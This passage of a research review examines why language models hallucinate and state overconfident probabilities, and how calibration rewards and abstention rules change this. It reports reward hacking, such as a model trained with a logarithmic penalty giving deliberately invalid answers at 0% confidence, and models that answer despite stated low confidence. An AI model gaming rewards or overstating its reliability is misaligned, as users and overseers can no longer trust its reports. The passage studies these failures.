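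If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and that text always answers birthday questions with a date, the model has no evidence favouring any date and gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and the model labels every date false because each falls just below it. Those labels are right for the false half of the pile and wrong for the true half, so err_sort is 1/2. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The valid replies are the true date and "I don't know", so |V| is 2, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

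The factor of 2 has two sources. The first is false statements above the cut-off. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The second is true statements below the cut-off. If the model is calibrated, it puts as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does. The few true statements there can receive very little of that probability, so nearly all of it goes to false ones.

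A model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know". In the birthday example, δ would then be 1, because the model would always write something that the training text never contains. The theorem allows this, but pretraining tends to lower δ. If δ is above zero, scaling some probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect training to make easy improvements of this kind.

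### The birthday bound

A second theorem gives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model may remember the birthdays it saw only once, but their share can be used to estimate how many birthdays it never saw, with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five birthday mentions so far concerns a person mentioned only once, the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is roughly one in five. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so this method gives no reason to expect errors on them, and models rarely get them wrong.

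The full bound subtracts some corrections from the share of facts seen once, which is written sr:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. If sr is 20%, there are 364 false dates and δ is zero, the bound is 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be close to 20%, so the bound can't be much higher than that.

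The birthday theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn at random from the possible ones. It also assumes that the answer can be written in only one way, that questions in use resemble those in the training data, and that the training data has no errors. These last three assumptions mostly favour the model, so real error rates could be higher. But the theorem covers only what a model can learn from its training examples. A model can do better if it looks up the birthday or has been trained further to abstain.

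Models can make errors even when the relevant information is common in their training text. They have often invented references, for example, although references to well-known papers appear many times in that text. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to store such facts, since a simple database built from the same text would be more reliable. Their extreme example is a trigram model, an early type that predicted each word from the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only the words "out of". The correct continuations are "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time across the two, however much text it was trained on.

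### Calibrated words and calibrated claims

A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated if each date is right one time in 365. But if it writes "10 September" with no warning, a reader sees a confident claim that is almost certainly false. The model could instead write "I don't know the date, and any guess would have about a 0.3% chance of being right." That is true, but a model that always wrote it would have a large δ if the training text simply gives dates.

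Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in its next-word predictions. This kind of calibration concerns how often the model writes various things, not whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so their argument doesn't conflict with the goal of having models state honest probabilities. The argument explains why a model fresh from pretraining so easily makes false statements, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would write "95%" next to a guess.

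### Scores that reward guessing

Later training aims to remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The penalty for an error, L, is then zero, so even a wild guess scores higher on average than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, including a set of graduate-level science questions, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a hallucination. Humanity's Last Exam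 reports calibration error but ranks models by accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues ran their own SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini and got results much like OpenAI's. The older o4-mini answered more questions correctly (20.6%, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini) but also got far more wrong (76.8%, compared with 20.8%). When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

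In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four larger models. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results on SimpleQA. The error rates are calculated from the reported scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
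|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one. But on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, GPT-5's score would fall from 0.49 to 0.42, and the other three models' scores would fall too.

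The experiment shows that using the check lowers accuracy, but not that any developer has rejected such a method for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA, so developers can resist the pressure from leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, but they argue that further progress would be easier if the main tests stopped penalizing abstention.

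The incentive from accuracy scoring also explains guessing better than it explains false confidence. If the grader accepts both answers, "1987, about 40% likely" gets the same score as "1987, definitely", so stating honest odds neither helps nor hurts a model's score. Something else must make the stated probabilities too high.

### What later training does to confidence

Preference training is one possible cause of overconfidence. People or other models compare pairs of replies, and the model being trained learns to produce replies like the ones they pick. If they pick confident wrong answers over hesitant right ones, the model may learn to sound sure.

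Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two earlier papers on possible causes of overconfidence. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score replies during training in place of human judges, often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame what they call preference collapse, in which a model concentrates its probability on the preferred answer and leaves too little for other answers that could be right.

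*The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026) follows two families of small models through the stages of training, one starting from Mistral 7B and the other from Llama 3.1 8B. Both are fine-tuned on sample answers and then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. The Llama family is also trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. At every stage, the models' probabilities for the first token of the answer become more concentrated on the top choice.

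More concentrated probabilities aren't overconfident if accuracy rises to match. If the probability a model gives its top choice rises from 60% to 80%, and its accuracy does too, the model is as well calibrated as before. *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026) found that later training stages can make a model more factual. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public versions from each stage, DPO increased both the number of claims that evidence supported and the number of questions the model declined. RLVR then raised the share of claims that were supported. These results measure whether claims are true rather than how sure the model is. Both papers could therefore be right, because a model can make fewer errors and be more certain of those it still makes.

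Reinforcement learning can also worsen calibration at one point in a reply and improve it at another. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (July 2026) measured models' confidence before and after they wrote out their reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning were poorly calibrated before reasoning, but afterwards their confidence was the most useful for picking out reliable answers. Models fine-tuned on a teacher's correct reasoning were about as confident in bad attempts as in good ones after reasoning. With a third method, called OPD, higher confidence after reasoning went with less reliable answers, so keeping only the most confident attempts made the final answers worse. A developer who measures confidence at only one point could easily misjudge a training method.

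### How much each cause explains

The comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues can roughly separate these causes. They tested each of the six models after pretraining, after the later training, and after the later training with the chat format, which marks the user's text and the model's. The table shows the calibration error in each condition, averaged over the six models. The errors cover all four options of each question, so a model that gave every option 100% would score 0.75.

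| How confidence was measured | Pretrained | After later training | With chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Later training clearly makes calibration worse on all four measures, and the chat format adds a little more error. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points from later training and 1.1 from the chat format, so worse answers don't explain the larger calibration errors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call later training the root cause of the miscalibration. Their claim fits the results for the probability of the answer letter, where the pretrained models were close to calibrated and about 70% of the final error appeared after pretraining.

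This explanation fits stated percentages less well, because nearly two thirds of the final error was already there after pretraining. A pretrained model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so some of its percentages may be close to arbitrary. It may also imitate how people express confidence, as Xiong and colleagues (2024, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) suggest, and people who write down how sure they are may tend to choose high numbers. If so, part of the overconfidence comes from pretraining, though not for the reason given in Kalai and colleagues' theorems.

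The share of errors that comes from guessing is easier to estimate for short factual questions. The two-answer check removed about two thirds of the errors made by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and one third of Claude Opus 4.5's. In those cases the model could have detected its uncertainty by answering again, so better incentives might well have prevented the error. Most of the remaining errors survived because the model gave the same wrong answer twice, and a penalty for errors would help only if the model had some other way to recognize them.

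Rare facts matter less on other tests. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and a model seldom fails a proof or calculation because it doesn't know a rare fact, such as someone's birthday. In *HalluHard*, models with web search still misreported sources they could have read, and gaps in the training text are unlikely to explain those errors.

Neither of Kalai and colleagues' arguments easily explains why the two models with 46% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had such different calibration errors, 20 points for one and 51 for the other. The models' developers faced the same leaderboard and probably used much of the same public text for pretraining. The difference more likely comes from how they trained the models after pretraining, or from how each model responds when asked for its confidence.

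## Can training make stated probabilities honest?

If later training can push a model's stated confidence too high, a different reward might bring it back down. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like accuracy scoring in tests, it gives no credit for stating an honest probability.

In practice, the stated probability tends to settle near the top of the scale. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63% of them right, with a calibration error of 37 points, the same error it would have if it had stated 100% for every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, meaning its stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. *The Easy, the Hard, and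 the Learnable* (2026) reports a similar change in a small mathematics model trained on correctness alone. During training, its token probabilities concentrated near 1 for both right and wrong answers.

### A reward for right answers and honest numbers

Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty from the usual reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

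reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term of the reward is the Brier penalty. With it, an answer stated at 90% earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the model scores highest on average when it states its honest probability. Its average score is then p², which rises with p, so the model still does best by giving its most likely answer. If a model thinks there is a 60% chance that a museum opened in 1987 and a 30% chance that it opened in 1988, it scores 0.36 on average by answering 1987 with 60% confidence and 0.09 by answering 1988 with 30% confidence. If it answers 1987 with 100% confidence, it averages only 0.20.

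Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer stated at 60% has an expected score of −0.24, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0%, scores a perfect 0. When Damani and colleagues tried this, the model's accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero. Accuracy did not collapse when they applied the penalty only to the stated probability and the model's analysis of its uncertainty, but the AUROC was just 0.53.

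The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can break the combined reward. Replace the Brier penalty with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. An honest 50% answer then expects 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% scores 0 + ln 1, which is 0. In general an honest answer expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative for every p between 0 and about 65%, so a model in that range would score higher by giving an answer certain to be false. A bigger bonus for right answers shrinks the range but can't eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Restricting the stated confidence to between 1% and 99% caps the penalty, and a bonus of 4.6 (the logarithm of 99) is then enough to eliminate the range.

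Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible outcomes, then had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave the invalid answer, while the one trained with the Brier penalty predicted 34% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 2 points. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic model didn't collapse in this way and was only slightly worse than the Brier model, so the logarithmic penalty may be a problem mainly where a model is usually unsure.

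### What the combined reward achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model couldn't answer some questions from the text. For each question, the model wrote 32 replies, each with reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a number between 0 and 1. Training then made the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

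The table shows the results on HotpotQA and, after the slashes, the averages for six unfamiliar tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the third row, a second model learned to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
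| Correctness only, with a second model | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tests, it halved the error compared with correctness-only training, but the remaining 21 points is still a lot. Luck also affected the averages. On one common-sense test, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because it usually stated probabilities of 85% to 100%.

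A separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. On unfamiliar tests, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.25.

The reward seems to matter more than the written analysis. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. *Escaping the Mode* extends the reward to several candidate answers with a probability for each, which would suit the dishwasher owner with three possible part numbers.

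### A small model against the frontier

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the same reward from the reader's threshold. As in Schervish's result, averaging over evenly spread thresholds gives a Brier-type reward, here 2qc − q², which equals c − (q − c)². They also tested a logarithmic version, limiting the stated confidence to keep the reward finite.

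Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with much larger models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA, which it had not been trained to answer. They simply asked the larger models to state their confidence as a number.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
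|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.56 |

On mathematics, the small model matched GPT-5's calibration and was much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration independently of how much it knows. The models compared are from 2025 and no longer at the frontier, but the result is impressive given the gap in size.

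The result on SimpleQA is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes the small model's calibration as on a par with that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error is 0.46, well above Grok 4's 0.31. A program that hid every answer with a stated probability under 50% and showed the rest would have made the right choice on 54% of the questions, compared with 94% for a program that hid every answer. Some of the training's benefit did transfer, since the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, with an AUROC of 0.70. Recalibration on labelled factual questions could then bring those probabilities into line with the model's actual accuracy.

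Wu and colleagues also had the model state a confidence for each step of a solution, although the training data marked only the final answer. One version multiplied these numbers to get the confidence in the whole solution. Ten steps at 80% give 11%, so the model could give a wrong solution a suitably low confidence without rating any single step low. Another version used the lowest number, so the model had to rate at least one step low to give the whole solution a low confidence. This version was better at identifying faulty steps, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.74.

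### Training a number or a decision

A developer could instead train the model to decide whether to answer or abstain based on a threshold stated in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried this first, with a random threshold for each question and a matching penalty for errors. It failed because the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold, and too often even when the threshold was zero.

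In October 2026, Terven and colleagues tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B. They trained the model to answer or abstain with four versions of reinforcement learning. Separately, they left the model unchanged and trained a selector, a copy of the model that estimates the probability that an answer is right. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, and a program showed only the answers whose estimated probability was above the threshold. The table averages the results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. At a threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t.

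| Method | Trivia questions answered | Share of answers wrong | Points per 100 questions | Points on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 20% | 23% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

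The selector answered more trivia questions than recalibrated P(True), and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, every method did worse than a program that always says "I don't know".

Reinforcement learning reduced errors, mostly by making the model abstain far more often. But the threshold had little effect on how often the model answered. Raising it from 65% to 85% cut the share of trivia questions the model answered by 2.0 percentage points when the reward depended on the threshold and by 2.2 points when it didn't. With the selector, the same change cut the share from 41% to 21%.

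The way reinforcement learning compares replies may be part of the explanation. Terven and colleagues subtract from each reply's reward the average reward of the other replies to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight replies, none of which abstain, and six are right. At either threshold, a right answer scores 0.29 above the average of the other seven, and a wrong one scores 0.86 below. Changing the threshold shifts all eight rewards by the same amount, so these differences stay the same. The threshold affects training only when some replies abstain and others don't.

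Training a model to state a probability avoids this problem because the reward covers every threshold. A probability also gives more information than a decision to answer or abstain. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. When they told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for a model trained with the combined reward. An abstention reward like this one teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, but can also teach it to abstain all the time.

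Terven and colleagues caution that their results don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning. They trained one model on 504 questions, and results varied so much between repeated runs that no version of reinforcement learning was reliably better than another. Their automatic grading was also strict. When they checked 150 responses by hand, they found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong, though correcting these labels barely changed the selector's lead on trivia.

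### One number for every question

A model can greatly increase its reward without learning which of its answers are wrong. Suppose half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance, so it is right 60% of the time.

| What the model states | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 100% for every answer | 0.20 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.36 |
| 90% or 30%, as appropriate | 0.45 |

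Lowering the constant from 100% to 60% achieves nearly two thirds of the possible gain and removes the calibration error. The remaining gain equals the variance of p across the questions, which is small when most questions are about equally hard.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training with the combined reward can get stuck close to this point. Before training, the models it examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that a model produces, so it rarely had a chance to reward low confidence. Qwen3-8B learned to shift between a few common numbers until they matched its average accuracy, without separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues' results for the same model fit this explanation, since its AUROC on HotpotQA reached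 only 0.58.

Training can also leave a model's stated confidence stuck at a value that is too low. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes runs in which a 3-billion-parameter model's stated confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy rose. In one run, which used a reward based on the Brier score, the model often expressed high confidence in its analysis and then gave a confidence of 10 out of 100.

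Supervised tuning, in which a model imitates examples that already contain a confidence figure, takes less compute than reinforcement learning but has a similar weakness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) based the figures on how often a model's repeated answers agreed. A filter removed the low-confidence examples, leaving 1,107, most of them labelled 95%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave uniformly high confidence after training on them. When the labels clustered at both extremes, it learned to separate two groups of answers but not the degrees of confidence between them. Chaudhry and colleagues guarded against uneven labels by capping the number of examples at each confidence level when they trained Gemini models to use phrases such as "highly unlikely".

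Other kinds of training also change a model's confidence more easily than its ability to spot errors. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studied models that train repeatedly on their own output. The models grew steadily more overconfident, while their accuracy and AUROC hardly changed.

### Unfamiliar questions and lost accuracy

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same models with each of these rewards on mathematics and tested them on six unfamiliar sets of questions. With Qwen3-8B, the average calibration error was 0.48 after correctness-only training, 0.31 with the method of Wu and colleagues and 0.22 with that of Damani and colleagues. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods cut the error from 0.50 to 0.22 and 0.20, but the AUROC was 0.51 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. That model had learned to state lower probabilities on unfamiliar questions, but those probabilities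 barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

Lee and Lee's own method reduced the error further, to 0.17 and 0.16. The model states a second number for its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the reward penalizes any gap between the two numbers, and if it is wrong, the reward penalizes confidence in the reasoning. These extra penalties mean the reward is no longer proper. If both have a weight of 1, an answer with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward when the model states 40%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from pushing the stated numbers down in general, which helps as long as the model is overconfident.

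In Lee and Lee's tests on mathematics, training with the combined reward left Qwen2.5-7B about 2 points less accurate than training on correctness alone, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 7 points less accurate. The derivation of the combined reward implies no conflict between accuracy and honesty, but it describes the best possible model rather than one produced by limited training.

Some of the lost accuracy is easy to recover. Damani and colleagues gave one model a short round of supervised tuning before training it on mathematics with the combined reward. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tests was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the supervised tuning. They found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

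These experiments all use questions with a single answer that a program can check. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier calibration training doesn't cover predicting whether an agent (a model that works through a long task in many steps) will eventually succeed.

### Does the number reflect the model's own state?

A model can state good probabilities by learning which questions are hard for any model, for example that the birthdays of obscure chemists are harder than capitals. These probabilities are useful to a reader, but they can't show which of two answers to the same question is right. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses twice at one question, gets it right once, and states 50% both times. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help anyone choose between the guesses.

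Comparing right and wrong attempts at equally difficult questions tests whether stated confidence reflects the particular attempt or only the question's difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this for four models on nine benchmarks. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 when difficulty was the same, so it contained information about the attempt itself. Damani and colleagues found some evidence of this in a model trained with the combined reward, whose stated confidence varied more between different solutions to a question than between repeated analyses of one solution.

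A stated probability that tracks whether an attempt is correct may still reflect only the written solution, since a confused solution looks unreliable to any competent reader. In the mathematics experiment, the second model, which read the finished solutions, had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the model trained with the combined reward when it rated its own solutions. If an outside reader predicts the errors as well as the model does, we don't need to assume that the model has information about its own reliability that the solution doesn't show.

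A more demanding test would change what a model knows while keeping the questions the same. A researcher could take 1,000 obscure museum dates and train a copy of the model on a random half, without any confidence figures. If the copy's stated confidence reflects what it knows, that confidence should rise for the dates it learned and stay about the same for the others. Difficulty couldn't explain the gap, because the two halves are equally hard, and an outside reader couldn't tell from the questions which dates the copy had learned.

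The researcher could also teach the copy some false dates. If the stated probability reflects the model's own state, it should rise for those dates too. The model would then be honestly reporting a false belief about the museum.

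## Do models act on their confidence when told the cost of an error?

A model can state an honest probability and still make a decision that doesn't fit it. By the threshold formula, a model that is 60% sure of an answer and is told the penalty for an error should answer if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, but abstain if a wrong answer loses three times as much.

A model told the penalty for an error may still answer when it should abstain, either because its confidence estimate is too high or because it has a good estimate and doesn't use it. We can't tell which from the score alone. A model that answers every question and gets 60% right receives the same score whether it estimated its chance of being right at 90% or, correctly, at 60%. An inflated estimate calls for recalibration or training, but if the model just isn't using a good estimate, a few lines of ordinary code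 can compare that estimate with the threshold for answering.

### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues want to build this test into existing benchmarks. Under their "open rubric", each question includes the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If errors score −1, for example, the prompt could include that penalty and an instruction to abstain when the model is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the prompt includes an instruction to guess, so ordinary accuracy remains one of the settings. They would rather change well-known tests than add new ones for hallucination, because new ones rarely reach the main leaderboards.

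In February 2026 they tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They told the models in the prompt that abstaining would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, equivalent to a penalty (L) of 0, 1, 3 or 9. They also ran the two-answer check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives points per hundred questions for penalties of 0 and 1.

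| Model | Told L = 0 | With check | L = 1, not told | With check | Told L = 1 | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Telling the models about the penalty of 1 raised their scores by 3 to 20 points. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher.

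The check improved every score when the prompt stated the rubric, although it had lowered all four on plain accuracy. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such techniques. The comparison at L = 0 slightly favors the check, because abstaining can't help there and they changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. But a developer could make the same change, since the system can use the stated rubric to choose the version.

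They interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. A calibrated model that followed the rule would average at least zero, but ignoring the threshold would also produce negative scores. Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that it had access to better information than it used. With the check and no mention of a penalty, its answers would have scored about 34 points per hundred at L = 3. When it was told about the 75% threshold and decided for itself whether to answer, it scored below zero. Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored about −26 even with the check, so answering twice missed many of its errors.

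### A good estimate, unused

A tester can separate the two failures by asking for the model's confidence along with its decision. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a test called RiskEval. They told ten models, most of them small or inexpensive, that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost an amount they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

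The models abstained about as often when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 as when it was 0.1. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Also telling the models to use that confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

GPT-5 nano's results on GPQA are the clearest case of a model not acting on its confidence. Its average stated confidence was 68%, with a calibration error of only 9 percentage points. At a penalty of 10, an answer with a 68% chance of being right loses about 2.5 points on average. But at penalties of 10 and above, the model made the decision its confidence implied only 0.5% of the time.

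Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold formula to the models' stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, instead of letting the models decide. The table shows the average results for penalties of 10 and above, where the threshold (t) is at least 91%. A right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t.

| Points per 100 questions | Humanity's Last Exam: model decides | Formula decides | GPQA: model decides | Formula decides |
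|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −51.7 | −16.9 | −6.3 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | −53.7 | −8.7 | −18.1 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (with reasoning) | −61.0 | −3.3 | −10.7 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | −68.8 | −0.4 | −27.4 | 0.0 |

The formula helped a lot, though mainly by making the models abstain. GPT-5 nano's score of 0.0 is what a program would get by declining every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models still scored below zero with the formula because their stated confidence was also too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of 50 points. On the easy GSM8K questions, the formula made little difference, and GPT-5 nano did slightly worse with it because the model understated its confidence.

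Wang and colleagues conclude that models lack the "strategic agency" to turn uncertainty into good decisions. This conclusion may be too broad. They asked the model for its "best answer", which favours answering, and never stated the threshold as a percentage. They also point out that a model's stated confidence may not be the estimate it acts on.

### Does confidence drive abstention at all?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers turned SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence in two ways before offering it the chance to abstain. "Calibrated confidence" is the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. For GPT-4o, it had a calibration error of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. Verbal confidence is the phrase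 the model chose from ten, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and it separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

The researchers then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. A 10-point rise in its calibrated confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. Verbal confidence improved the prediction in all four models tested, so the models seem to base the decision on more than the options' probabilities.

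GPT-4o still used its confidence inefficiently. Its accuracy rose only from 64% on all questions to 69% on the ones it chose to answer. By a rough calculation, accuracy would have been about 94% if a program had picked the same number of questions by taking those with the highest values of a score with an AUROC of 0.90.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged the model's activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and subtracted the average for 25 where the preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activations on new questions reduced abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence and a quarter to changes in how the model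 acted on a given level of confidence.

The experiment shows that this internal pattern controls abstention, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence in an answer. The 50 questions differed in how strongly the model leaned towards the abstention option, so the pattern may partly encode the inclination to abstain. The measure of shifting confidence also includes the probability of that option, which is close to the outcome the measure is supposed to explain. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59% to 54% as abstention dropped from 66.5% to 7.0%, partly because Gemma's confidence was already a weak guide to accuracy (AUROC 0.62).

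In a final experiment, the prompt gave the threshold as a percentage. It told the model to estimate its chance of being right without writing the number down, then to answer only if that estimate was above the threshold. Abstention rose with the threshold, as it should. GPT-4o was too cautious, however. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × (confidence in %) − 97.6

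At 80% confidence this gives 46%, but a model that followed the instruction would have switched at 80%. In RiskEval, by contrast, models answered far too often.

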